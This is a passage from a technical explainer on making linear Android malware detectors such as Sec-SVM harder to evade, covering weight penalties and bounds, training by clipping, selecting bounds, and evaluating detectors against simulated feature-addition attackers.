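*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) gives a more general argument for penalizing the largest weight. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor considered a detector trained to minimize its loss when an adversary disturbs the training files as harmfully as some limit allows. They proved that this is equivalent to training on the undisturbed files with a penalty on the weights. The kind of limit on the disturbance determines the kind of penalty.

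If $\delta_i$ is the disturbance of file $i$ and $c$ is the limit on the total size of all the disturbances, the two equivalent problems are

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i-\delta_i)\bigr)$$

and

$$\min_{w,b}\ \ c\,\lVert w\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert$ is a norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. Which norm to use depends on how the problem measures the disturbances, as shown by this example with weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 and a limit of 1.

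| Limit on the disturbance | Matching penalty | Largest change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature may change by up to 1 | Sum of the absolute weights (1-norm) | 1.1 |
| The squared changes may sum to 1 | Square root of the sum of squared weights (2-norm) | 0.7 |
| The absolute changes may sum to 1 | Largest absolute weight (infinity-norm) | 0.6 |

In the last row, the adversary does the most damage by putting the whole change in the feature with the largest weight. In the first row, every feature can change at once, so every weight adds to the damage. The middle row corresponds to the ordinary SVM, whose objective uses the sum of squared weights without the square root. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions give the same detectors once $C$ is adjusted.

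A disturbance that uses the whole limit changes the scores by at most $c\lVert w\rVert$ in total, so it can't raise the loss by more than that. If no linear detector can separate the training data perfectly, each one misclassifies at least one file, which already adds to the loss. The adversary can use the whole limit on that file and raise the loss by exactly $c\lVert w\rVert$. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus the penalty.

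Demontis and colleagues used this result to explain why Sec-SVM should resist evasion. The ordinary SVM protects against noise that changes almost every feature slightly. An attacker who wants to leave few traces changes a few features completely, which is more like the last row of the table. On this view, training should penalize the largest weight.

The match with evasion is only approximate, because all the training apps share a single limit. With a limit of 10, the adversary could change ten features in one app or one feature in each of ten apps, but not ten features in each of 30,000 apps. Xu and colleagues chose a shared limit because, they argue, allowing the worst disturbance in every app at once makes a detector too cautious when the disturbances are ordinary noise. But an attacker can modify every malicious app, so Globerson and Roweis's separate limit for each app describes evasion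 better.

The exact equivalence also requires that no linear detector separates the training files perfectly. Drebin has so many features that one might. If one does, the penalized objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because that half of the proof doesn't need the condition. The theorem is a good reason to match the penalty to the expected attack, but it doesn't give the number of features an attacker must add to a new app.

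### What an attacker can do with K whole changes

The noise in the last row differs from evasion in another way. With a limit of 10, it could change a single feature by 10. A feature that records only whether something is present can change by at most 1, so an attacker who has used the largest weight must move on to the next. The exact damage from $K$ changes is therefore the sum of the $K$ largest usable weights:

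$$A_K = a_1+a_2+\dots+a_K\ \le\ K a_1\ \le\ K\max_k|w_k|$$

Here $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are again the reductions available for the file, from largest to smallest. An attacker who can only add features can't use the largest absolute weight if that weight is positive or if the file already has the feature. Even when the attacker can use it, multiplying it by $K$ can greatly overestimate the total reduction.

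This difference can change which detector is better. Suppose detector A has one feature with a weight of −0.5 and many with −0.1, while all the negative weights in detector B are −0.2. If all these features are absent from a file, the best attack lowers its score by:

| Added features | Detector A | Detector B | Upper bound for A | Upper bound for B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
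| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Detector B is safer than detector A against up to three additions, and the two are equally safe against four. Detector A is safer against five or more, even though its largest weight is more than twice as big as B's. Penalizing only the largest weight would still favour B. The margins are equal in this example, but in practice training would affect them as well as the weights.

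A defender who knows the attacker's likely budget $K$ could instead penalize the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. This penalty is the largest absolute weight when $K = 1$ and the sum of all absolute weights when $K$ equals the number of features. Budgets in between would balance these two penalties. The deletion method of Globerson and Roweis uses such a sum, calculated separately for each training file.

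The defender rarely knows the attacker's budget, but a limit on the largest weight gives a bound for every budget at once. It also avoids having to find the $K$ largest weights during training. The bound is close to exact when tight limits push many weights to the same size.

### Even weights require more features

A detector is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Sparse detectors need less memory, and the defender doesn't have to extract features with zero weight, which matters on a phone. But a sparse detector can't spread its decision across many features, so sparsity can conflict with security.

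Suppose ten features appear in every harmless training file and in none of the malware. The detector starts every file at a score of 1 and must bring harmless files down to −1 to avoid any hinge loss. It can do this by giving one of these features a weight of −2 or each of the ten a weight of −0.2. Both detectors classify the training files equally well and leave malware with a score of 1. With a threshold of zero, an attacker must add one feature to evade the detector with sparse weights and six to evade the one with even weights.

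The penalties rank these versions differently. The table adds a third version, which has the ten weights of −0.2 and ninety more of either 0.05 or −0.05 on features that contribute nothing useful. The combined penalties give equal importance to their two parts.

| Penalty | One weight of −2 | Ten of −0.2 | Ten of −0.2 and ninety of size 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
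| Half the sum of squares | 2 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Largest absolute weight | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Elastic net | 2 | 1.1 | 3.41 |
| Octagonal | 2 | 1.1 | 3.35 |

Penalizing the sum of absolute weights treats ten small weights the same as one large weight with the same total. If one feature separated the files slightly better than the others, this penalty would tend to put all the weight on that feature. But the penalty does remove useless features, because even a small weight adds to the sum.

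Penalizing only the largest weight has the opposite effect. An SVM with this penalty, called an infinity-norm SVM, minimizes

$$\max_k |w_k| + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The other weights can all grow to the size of the largest one without adding to the penalty, so many end up equally large. The penalty also does not push the ninety useless weights to zero, as the table shows.

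When the features are equally good, the ordinary SVM's penalty is already lower for ten small weights than for one large one. The SVM learns large weights when a few features are noticeably better than the rest.

The elastic net combines the sum of absolute weights with the sum of squares. The absolute part removes weak features, while the squared part spreads weight among features that tend to occur together. The octagonal penalty replaces the squared part with the largest absolute weight:

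$$(1-\rho)\sum_{k=1}^{d}|w_k| + \rho\max_k|w_k|$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the penalty considers only the sum, and at 1 only the largest weight. The name comes from its shape for two features, since the pairs of weights that have the same penalty form an octagon.

The two combinations give almost the same numbers in the table, but they treat other sets of weights differently. Squaring penalizes every moderately large weight more heavily. The octagonal penalty adds an extra term only for the largest weight, so several other weights can rise to the same level without increasing that term. The octagonal penalty therefore suits a defender who wants a small set of features with fairly equal weights.

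The octagonal penalty comes from the study of linear classifiers and malicious PDF files described in the previous section. It was meant as a compromise between security and sparsity, but experiments on spam and malware showed that it can improve both. This is possible because an SVM may give small weights to many features that barely help while relying heavily on a few others. Removing the small weights makes the detector sparser, and evening out the rest makes it harder to evade.

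However, an attacker could insert the same keyword into a PDF file repeatedly, so the largest usable weight matters more in PDF detection than in Drebin, where each feature can change only once. The study's results therefore support the octagonal penalty but do not show how large its benefit would be for detecting Android malware.

A secure detector also cannot be arbitrarily sparse. If only eight features have negative weights and none is below −0.1, adding all eight lowers a file's score by at most 0.8, so malware that scores more than 0.8 above the threshold cannot evade detection by additions alone. But those eight features can also offset a harmless file's suspicious features by at most 0.8, so the detector may flag too many harmless files. Keeping false alarms low without large negative weights usually requires many small ones.

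### Limits for individual features

Sec-SVM keeps the ordinary SVM's objective and adds a box constraint, a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

Limiting every weight to between $-c$ and $c$ is closely related to penalizing the largest absolute weight. Suppose training with such a penalty produces a detector whose largest absolute weight is 0.3. Training with a limit of 0.3 instead of the penalty can produce the same detector. If another detector within the limit had a lower loss, it would also have had a lower penalized objective, because its largest absolute weight is no greater. The same argument works when the objective also includes a penalty on squared weights.

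With a penalty, the defender chooses its strength and learns the largest weight only after training, whereas a box constraint limits in advance how much adding one feature can lower the malware score. Under the box constraint, a very useful feature's weight can't exceed its limit, even if a larger weight would prevent many errors. Both methods keep the objective convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best one.

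Demontis and colleagues preferred the box constraint because features differ in how easily an attacker can manipulate them. The attacker they simulated could remove features only from the code, so large positive weights on manifest features don't help that attacker, and their upper limits can be loose. Upper limits still matter for code features, and lower limits matter for both kinds. A single penalty on the largest absolute weight would restrict all weights equally in both directions.

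Lower limits can vary too. Suppose the defender can detect and discard most unused permissions before scoring an app, but has no good way to spot unused web addresses. The defender might then allow weights down to −0.3 for permissions and only −0.05 for web addresses. An attacker facing a margin of 1.1 would need at least 23 additions if limited to web addresses. If one added permission escaped the check, it would lower the score by up to 0.3, and the attacker would still need at least 17 web addresses. With a common lower limit of −0.3, four web addresses might be enough.

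Tight limits on the weights of easily added features make the detector rely on other information, and the loss of accuracy depends on how informative the restricted features were. In their experiments, Demontis and colleagues used one lower and one upper limit for all features, which left only two limits to choose but ignored the differences between features. Setting every lower limit to zero would rule out additive attacks, but then no feature could count as evidence that a file is harmless.

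The other methods suit some detectors better. Averaging requires no change to the training algorithm, so an operator can apply it to an existing SVM. Deletion training fits small feature sets where features are likely to go missing. The octagonal penalty makes sense when memory is scarce and an attacker can manipulate all features about equally easily. Drebin's features range from permissions in the manifest to web addresses in unused code, so separate limits are the most natural way to use what the defender knows about the attacker.

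## Training with bounded weights and setting the bounds

Sec-SVM is trained like an ordinary SVM, except that after each small adjustment to the weights, the program moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit. Choosing the limits is harder, because loose limits give little protection against evasion, while tight ones make the detector miss more unmodified malware.

### The training problem

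Demontis and colleagues combine the ordinary SVM's objective with a lower and an upper limit on each weight:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}\quad\text{for every } k$$

The constant $b$ has no bounds, because an attacker who edits a file can't change it. The same bounds on the weights work with other loss functions and penalties, so a defender could use them in a logistic regression.

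The problem is convex. If two sets of weights respect the limits, so does their average, since the average of two numbers between −0.2 and 0.5 is also in that range. The objective at the average is also never higher than the average of the two objectives. The objective therefore falls along the straight line from any other allowed set of weights to the best one, and the whole line stays within the limits. Because of the squared term, there is only one best set of weights. If two training programs solve the same problem and return clearly different weights, at least one of them stopped before reaching the best set.

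### One update, with numbers

The program starts from random weights within the limits and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training files and compute their scores.
2. Compute the direction in which the objective rises fastest for that batch.
3. Move every weight a small step in the opposite direction.
4. Clip the weights, so that any weight beyond a limit returns to the limit.
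5. Update the constant in the same way, without clipping.
6. Recompute the objective, and stop if it has changed by less than a small amount.

The direction in step 2 is a subgradient, a slope that is also defined where the hinge loss has a kink. A file affects it only if its hinge loss is above zero. With $S$ for the files in the batch that meet this condition, the subgradients for weight $k$ and for the constant are

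$$g_k = w_k - C\sum_{i\in S} y_i x_{ik}, \qquad g_b = -C\sum_{i\in S} y_i$$

Each malware file in $S$ raises the weights of its features by $C$ times the step size, and each harmless file in $S$ lowers the weights of its own features by the same amount. The term $w_k$ moves every weight towards zero.

Suppose there are three features, every weight must lie between −0.2 and 0.5, $C$ is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The current weights are 0.45, −0.18 and 0.10, and the constant is −0.10. The batch has one malware file, which contains feature 1, and two harmless files, one with features 2 and 3 and the other with only feature 2. The malware scores 0.35 and the harmless files score −0.18 and −0.28. All three scores are too close to zero, so all three files affect the update.

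| | Current value | Subgradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature 1 | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.18 | 1.82 | −0.362 | −0.2 |
| Feature 3 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Constant | −0.10 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The objective for these three files drops from 2.31 to 2.04. Without the limits, the same step would have lowered it to 1.75. Most of the difference comes from feature 2, which would otherwise have become much stronger evidence that a file is harmless.

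Demontis and colleagues halve the step size every 100 training updates. They try several multiples of the step size, from 10 to 70, and tune these settings on part of the training data. With 30,000 training files, the first step size is between about 0.03 and 0.2.

If implemented as written, the published formula gives training errors too little importance relative to the penalty on the weights, because it adds up the errors in the batch without scaling them up to the whole training set. With a batch of 100 files out of 30,000, the errors get only 1/300 of their proper importance. Multiplying the batch's sum by 300 corrects this. Herzog and colleagues avoid the problem by using all the training files in every update, which takes longer per step but removes the randomness of sampling batches.

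### Why clipping has to happen during training

Training an ordinary SVM and clipping its weights afterwards generally gives a worse detector than bounding the weights during training, though it is simpler. Suppose a malware file has three features with weights of 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the constant is −1, so the file scores 1. The last two weights are small because those features also appear in some harmless files.

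Clipping the finished weights at 0.7 leaves 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, so the file's score drops to 0.1. If the program clips during training instead, the file has a hinge loss again once the first weight stops at 0.7. Later updates then raise the other two weights, perhaps to 0.65 each, which brings the score back to 1. With a threshold of zero and no weight below −0.2, an attacker must add at least one feature to evade the detector clipped after training and at least six to evade the one clipped during training.

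Clipping the weights at the end of training isn't enough, because the best value of each weight in a malware detector depends on the others. A file's features together determine whether its score passes the threshold.

### Why most weights end up at a limit

The subgradient explains why tight limits push most weights to one limit or the other. Training settles when no weight can move in a direction that lowers the objective. At that point, each weight is

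$$w_k = C\,(n_k^{+} - n_k^{-}), \text{ clipped to its limits}$$

where $n_k^{+}$ is the number of malware training files that contain feature $k$ and still have a hinge loss, and $n_k^{-}$ is the same count for harmless files. A file whose loss has just reached zero counts as a fraction between 0 and 1.

Suppose a feature appears in five malware files with a nonzero hinge loss and two such harmless files. With $C = 1$, its weight would be 3 without limits, so it stops at the upper limit. A surplus of one file is enough to reach a limit of 0.5. Only features with nearly balanced counts keep a weight between the limits. Tightening the limits also leaves more files with a hinge loss, which tends to increase the surpluses.

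*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) reports how much individual features contributed to the classification of an app from the FakeInstaller family. Under Sec-SVM, the ten most influential features each made up between 3.39% and 3.51% of the total contribution. Under an SVM that can learn curved boundaries, the top ten ranged from 3.49% to 10.35%.

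The formula also shows that the effect of a bound depends on $C$. With $C = 0.01$, a feature needs a surplus of 50 files to reach a weight of 0.5, so a bound of 0.5 may affect few features. The same bound therefore has different effects in two studies that use different values of $C$ or different amounts of data.

### When training stops too early

Pierazzi and colleagues wrote their own implementation of Sec-SVM to attack, using PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. A single-layer network with one output computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so it can represent the same detectors as a linear SVM. They clipped the network's weights to the bounds after each update.

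They first searched for good training settings without the bound, trying two update methods, batches of 1 to 4,096 files, step sizes from 0.00001 to 1, and 5 to 100 passes through the data. The best combination was batches of 1,024 files, a step size of 0.0001 and 75 passes. With these settings, the network still didn't converge as well as LIBLINEAR, a program written specifically for linear classifiers, which they used for the ordinary SVM. They attribute Sec-SVM's lower performance partly to the poorer convergence and partly to the defence itself. They also checked their implementation with Demontis and colleagues, who had designed the method.

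The usual stopping test doesn't reveal this kind of problem. It ends training when the objective hardly changes between updates, which also happens when the steps are tiny. The 2017 schedule keeps halving the step size, so the test will eventually end training even if the weights are still far from their best values.

A better test is to run the same program with bounds so loose that no weight reaches them. The result should match that of a dedicated SVM program trained on the same objective. If it detects less malware, the training program is causing the shortfall, and researchers who ignore this will wrongly attribute the shortfall to the bounds.

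Herzog and colleagues' results show how hard it is to separate the two causes. They tried bounds from ±0.125 to ±8, each with three values of $C$, and measured F1 on apps from the first half of 2022. Bounds of ±0.5 with $C = 1$ came within 0.001 of the best result, so looser bounds would have improved F1 very little. But on apps from the following 30 months, Sec-SVM's F1 was 26.9 and the ordinary SVM's was 30.5. The bounds may have lowered F1 more on newer apps, or some of the gap may come from the different program used to train the ordinary SVM.

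### A rule that puts clean detection first

Demontis and colleagues chose their bounds by testing each candidate with and without simulated attacks. They gave all features the same two limits, with a lower limit of −1, −0.5 or −0.1 and an upper limit of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. For each of the nine pairs, they computed

$$r = A + \lambda S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m$$

and kept the pair with the highest $r$. Here $A$ is the detection rate on unmodified malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and $A_m$ is the detection rate after a white-box attacker has changed up to $m$ features in each malware file. $S$ averages the results over budgets from one change to $M$ changes. They measured all of this by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth and rotating until each fifth has served as the test set.

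They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 so that the search wouldn't sacrifice too much clean detection. $S$ can't exceed 1, so even a detector that withstands every attack gains only 0.01 over one that withstands none. The rule therefore never gives up more than one percentage point of clean detection, however much security that would add. In practice it picks the most secure candidate among those with almost equal accuracy.

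There is another way to read $\lambda$. Suppose attackers modify a share $q$ of all malware and leave the rest alone. The overall detection rate is then $(1-q)A + qS$, and the pair of limits that maximizes this also maximizes $A + \lambda S$ with

$$\lambda = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

$\lambda$ should be 0.01 if attackers modify about 1% of the malware, about 0.11 if they modify 10%, and 1 if they modify half. Few defenders know this share, but it is easier to discuss than an abstract trade-off number. The calculation assumes that attackers use all budgets up to $M$ equally often, so the choice of $M$ also matters.

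The one-point limit on lost detection applies only among the nine candidates, which don't include the unbounded detector. Even the loosest candidate capped weights at 1, well below the ordinary SVM's largest weight of about 2.5. The rule therefore doesn't count any detection lost by imposing that cap.

### Rules that only look at unmodified files

Melis and colleagues used a simpler rule. They tried limits of ±0.1, ±0.25 and ±0.5 with five values of $C$, and chose the combination with the highest detection rate at 1% false positives. When two combinations had detection rates within a percentage point, they took the one that restrained the weights more because they expected it to resist attacks better. On two collections of Android apps, one from 2010–2012 and the other from 2014–2016, they typically chose limits of ±0.25. Sec-SVM then detected slightly less unmodified malware than the other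 classifiers they tested.

The preference in near-ties is important because clean detection doesn't measure the protection that tight limits give. A rule based on clean detection alone would therefore not favor tight limits.

Pierazzi and colleagues started with the largest weight of the detector without a bound as the limit. They kept lowering the limit until the weights were spread about as evenly as in the 2017 work, provided that the AUC didn't fall by more than 2%. AUC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malware file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and one that guesses has 0.5.

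Their paper's main text gives the resulting limit as 0.25, but its appendix gives 0.2. For a fixed margin, the lower limit would raise the guaranteed number of additions by about a quarter, so anyone reproducing the detector should test both.

### How a small loss of AUC can hide a large loss of detection

The test set in the 2020 study contained 5,952 malware samples. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM flagged 5,330 of them (90%) and Sec-SVM flagged 4,108 (69%). Sec-SVM therefore missed 1,222 more samples, although the selection rule allowed a loss of only 2% in AUC.

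These figures are compatible because AUC weights every false positive rate equally, including rates that no operator would accept. Suppose a bound reduces the detection rate from 90% to 70% wherever the false positive rate is below 1%, and changes nothing elsewhere. The affected range is 1% of the curve's width, so the AUC falls by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Even if the detection rate in that range fell from 90% to zero, the AUC would fall by only 0.009. Limiting the loss of AUC to 2% therefore does almost nothing to protect the detection rate in the range where malware detectors operate.

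The drop from 90% to 69% doesn't isolate the effect of the bound either. Both detectors flagged files that scored above zero, but this threshold may have given them different false positive rates. If Sec-SVM flagged fewer harmless files than the SVM, lowering its threshold to match the SVM's false positive rate would catch some of the malware it missed. If it flagged more, the gap at equal false positive rates would be larger than 21 points. Sec-SVM's training also converged less well, as described above. The figures come from a single random split of the data, because the full set of experiments took about a month to run.

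A fair comparison would train both detectors on the same data with the same program, changing only the weight bounds, and set both thresholds at the same false positive rate. The results on the 1,222 samples show that this particular Sec-SVM was much less useful at its default threshold, but until someone runs that comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss is unavoidable for any Sec-SVM.

### Where the lost detection comes from

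Bounding the weights leaves training with fewer detectors to choose from, so the minimum of the training objective can only stay the same or rise. Detection on new files usually gets worse too, although a mild bound can occasionally improve it by keeping the detector from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

A bounded detector is most likely to miss malware with few suspicious features. With a constant of −1 and an upper limit of 0.25 on each weight, a file needs at least four features at the limit to reach a threshold of zero, and eight to reach a score of 1. An ordinary SVM could flag a file because of one feature with a weight of 1.2. Malware that is recognizable only by a single unusual API call or web address may therefore escape a bounded detector even if the attacker has not modified it to evade detection.

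Training can raise the constant to catch such files, but this also moves every harmless file closer to the threshold. The detector then needs negative weights to bring the harmless files back down, and the lower limit restricts how far each weight can reduce the score. A harmless app with few recognizable features may not have enough features with negative weights to stay below the threshold. The operator can also lower the threshold, but this causes more false alarms.

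### Different limits for positive and negative weights

An attacker who only adds features can't exploit a large positive weight, and such a weight can help the defender by moving malware further above the detection threshold. A defender who expects additive attacks should therefore set a tight lower limit on the weights and a loose upper one.

If weights are limited to between −0.1 and 0.5, for example, an attacker must add at least five harmless-looking features to cancel out one suspicious feature at the upper limit. With limits of −0.5 and 0.5, one can be enough. The tighter lower limit can also cause false alarms. A legitimate messaging app that needs permission to send text messages may need five harmless-looking features to offset that permission, and it will be wrongly flagged if it has only three.

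The unequal limits that Demontis and colleagues selected were probably −0.1 and 0.5 in most runs, since Sec-SVM's largest absolute weight averaged 0.5. With $\lambda$ so small, the larger upper limit was most likely selected because it helped detect unmodified malware, even though it also made removing features more effective for attackers.

Melis and colleagues, by contrast, used upper and lower limits of equal size but simulated only attackers who add features. Their upper limits may have reduced detection without making those attacks harder. Equal limits do shorten the search, because there is one number to choose instead of two.

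Herzog and colleagues tested the extreme case, a lower limit of zero, using the same program as for their Sec-SVM and an upper limit of 2. This detector's F1 on unmodified apps was 23.6, compared with 26.9 for Sec-SVM with limits of ±0.5. Ignoring evidence that an app is harmless therefore lowered F1 by about three points, or somewhat more if the higher upper limit raised this detector's score.

Demontis and colleagues left setting separate weight bounds for individual features to future work. They warn that it may be very difficult to tell which features are hard to manipulate, in which case treating all features alike may be better.

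### How many features to keep

The limits apply to the features the detector uses, and most versions of Sec-SVM use 10,000. Demontis and colleagues found more than a million features in their apps and reduced the number to save computation. They ranked each feature by the absolute difference between its frequencies in malware and in harmless apps, then kept the top 10,000. A permission found in 60% of malware and 5% of harmless apps has a difference of 0.55 and is kept. A web address found in 0.1% of malware and no harmless apps has a difference of only 0.001, so it may be dropped even though it appeared only in malware. They report that dropping the lower-ranked features didn't noticeably reduce the ordinary SVM's accuracy.

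Others have kept the same number of features but ranked them differently. Pierazzi and colleagues ranked features with a linear model that penalizes squared weights, and Herzog and colleagues ranked them by the absolute weights of an ordinary linear SVM. These rankings account for how features work together, but they may suit a bounded detector less well. When several features carry the same information, an ordinary SVM splits the weight between them, so each one ranks lower. A bounded detector needs these duplicates because it can't put all the weight on one of them.

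In the apps that Herzog and colleagues studied, a list of 10,000 features covers a median of 28% of an app's strings. The rest don't affect the detector's score, so an app with 200 strings may have only about 56 that do.

A longer list gives the defender more features over which to spread the evidence, so tight limits should hurt detection less, particularly for malware with few features on the short list. But more features can also add noise. When Herzog and colleagues increased the list to 100,000, the F1 of their linear detector with no negative weights fell from 23.6 to 20.4, while their other detectors of the same kind improved. They didn't repeat this test for Sec-SVM.

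Adding a string that isn't on the detector's feature list leaves the score unchanged, so a longer list gives the attacker more useful strings to choose from. Herzog and colleagues worked with 33,280 pieces of code from harmless apps that an attacker might insert. Only 3,143 of them made a distinct change to the 10,000 features, compared with 7,694 when a detector used every string.

If many features have the lowest allowed weight, though, having more of them doesn't reduce the minimum number an attacker must add. An attacker who needs 15 features with weight −0.1 gains little from having 5,000 to choose from instead of 1,000, unless the extra ones are easier to add or a single edit can add several of them.

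None of these rankings reflects how easily an attacker can add a feature. Of the 10,000 features in the 2017 study, 3,777 were network addresses and 3,029 were suspicious API calls. An attacker can place either in code that never runs. Before setting any limits, a defender could remove harmless-looking features of this kind from the list and measure how much detection drops.

### Plotting the trade-off and picking a point

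Training a series of detectors with progressively tighter bounds and plotting their detection rates is more informative than selecting the bounds with a single formula, because the plot shows how quickly detection falls as the bounds tighten. Results under attack can be plotted using the guaranteed detection rate described earlier.

1. Set aside validation files that are newer than the training files, and test files that are newer still. Choose the features using the training files alone.
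2. Train a detector with very loose limits and check it against a dedicated SVM program. Note its most negative and most positive weights.
3. Starting from the most negative weight, halve the lower limit several times. Combine each value with a few upper limits and train a detector for each pair.
4. For each detector, set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the harmless validation files.
5. Compute the detection rate without an attack, and the guaranteed rate after, say, 5, 10 and 20 additions.
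6. Plot the rate without an attack on one axis and the rate under attack on the other. Discard any detector that another one beats on both.

The threshold must be reset for each detector because changing the weight bounds shifts all the scores. With only 1,000 harmless validation files, the 1% threshold depends on just ten of them and will be imprecise. Repeating the calculation on different subsets of the files shows how much the points move.

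Here are invented results for five lower limits, with the same upper limit throughout:

| Lower limit | Detection without attack | Detection after 10 additions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94% | 2% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 12% |
| −0.2 | 91% | 55% |
| −0.1 | 86% | 68% |
| −0.05 | 70% | 62% |

The detector with a limit of −0.05 is worse than the one with −0.1 in both columns, so the defender can drop it. Its weights are smaller, but its margins shrank even more.

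The choice among the other four depends on how common attacks are. If attackers modify fewer than about 5% of malware files, each with ten additions, the detector without a limit catches the most malware overall. Between 5% and 28%, a limit of −0.2 is best, and above 28%, a limit of −0.1 is best. A limit of −0.5 is never best in this example, because it reduces detection somewhat and adds little security. A rule with $\lambda = 0.01$ would result in the detector without a limit.

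A defender who can't estimate the share of modified malware can instead decide how much detection of unmodified malware to give up. A defender willing to lose three percentage points would choose a bound of −0.2, while one willing to lose only one point would have to accept the looser bound of −0.5. The loss should be measured in the detection rate at the false positive rate the defender will use, because a small drop in AUC can accompany a much larger drop in that detection rate.

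After choosing a detector, the defender should measure it once on the test files. Its validation results tend to be slightly too good because the defender used them to choose it.

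## Testing the detector with simulated attacks on its feature vectors

The guaranteed detection rate assumes an attacker who knows every weight. Most real attackers know less, so researchers also simulate weaker ones. Comparing the detection rates for these attackers shows how much a detector's security depends on keeping its weights secret.

### Five attackers, from no knowledge to full knowledge

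Demontis and colleagues tested their detectors against five levels of attacker:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Leaves the malware as it is |
| Generic obfuscation | Nothing about the detector | Runs a commercial tool that disguises code |
| Imitation | The feature list, and a collection of similar apps | Makes malware resemble the harmless apps in the collection |
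| Substitute model | The same, plus the learning method | Trains a detector on the collection and attacks that |
| Full knowledge | The features, weights and threshold | Attacks the detector itself |

The first level gives the ordinary detection rate as a baseline. At the second level, the attacker disguises the code with a tool that companies use to stop others from copying their apps. The tool changes some features, but without regard to their weights.

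The other three attackers all use the greedy attack and differ only in the weights they rank. An imitation attack, also called mimicry, estimates each weight from how common the feature is in the attacker's own collection:

$$\hat w_k = p(\text{feature } k \mid \text{malware}) - p(\text{feature } k \mid \text{harmless})$$

If a feature appears in 10% of the malware and 30% of the harmless apps, its estimated weight is −0.20. An attacker with a substitute model trains an SVM on the collection and uses the SVM's weights as estimates. An attacker with full knowledge uses the detector's true weights.

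Suppose a malware file has a margin of 1.0 and lacks these four features:

| Feature | True weight | Substitute model's estimate | Share of malware / harmless apps | Imitation estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −0.7 | −0.5 | 4% / 12% | −0.08 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.2 | 10% / 30% | −0.20 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.4 | 20% / 45% | −0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% / 50% | −0.30 |

An attacker with full knowledge evades detection by adding A and B, which lowers the score by 1.1. An attacker with the substitute model adds A, C and then B, so needs three additions. The imitation attacker starts with D, which raises the score, and needs all four features. Feature D is more common in harmless apps, but it might appear there mainly alongside C. An SVM can account for this because it sets all the weights together, while the imitation estimate considers each feature separately.

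Bounding the weights makes the ranking of features by weight less important. If hundreds of features have a weight of −0.1, an attacker can choose any of them and only has to get the sign right. Demontis and colleagues note that if all the weights had the same absolute value, an attacker could pick features at random from those worth changing. A bound can therefore force an attacker to add more features while making them easier to choose.

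### Plotting detection against the number of changes

To compare attackers, researchers plot the detection rate against the number of features changed. They set the threshold on unmodified files, for example at a false positive rate of 1%, and keep it fixed. For each number of changes, they modify every malware file in the test set, using the attacker's estimates of the weights only to choose which features to change. They then score the modified files with the true weights and record the share that the detector still flags.

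The curve for an attacker with full knowledge is the guaranteed detection rate described earlier. If the curve for another attacker allowed the same kinds of changes falls below it, the simulation has a programming error.

The whole curve is more informative than a single ratio between two detectors, because the ratio depends on the detection rate at which they are compared. Suppose detector A's detection rate falls to 60% after two changes and to 20% after ten, while detector B's falls to 60% after 15 changes and to 20% after 30. Detector B then withstands 7.5 times as many changes as detector A when compared at 60%, but only three times as many at 20%.

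The SecML tutorial draws such a curve for an ordinary SVM on the reduced Drebin data, with an attack that only adds features and a detection threshold set for 2% false positives. Adding fewer than ten features got half the malware past the detector. But the tutorial attacks just ten malware samples to keep the running time to about a minute, so each sample moves the curve by ten percentage points. If five of ten samples evade detection, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The tutorial demonstrates the method well, but a real test needs hundreds of samples.

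### The 2017 test of Sec-SVM

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones from the Drebin collection. They counted an app as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. Leaving out the doubtful cases, those flagged by one to four scanners, probably made detection easier.

They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results. Each time, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them and gave the other half to the simulated attackers as their collection. The remaining apps, about 67,000 including roughly 3,000 malicious ones, formed the test set.

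The three main detectors were the ordinary SVM, the average of 50 SVMs and Sec-SVM, all trained with $C = 1$ on the same 10,000 features. Without an attack, the averaged detector did best, detecting over 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly worse. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the simulated attackers couldn't remove, detected considerably less malware.

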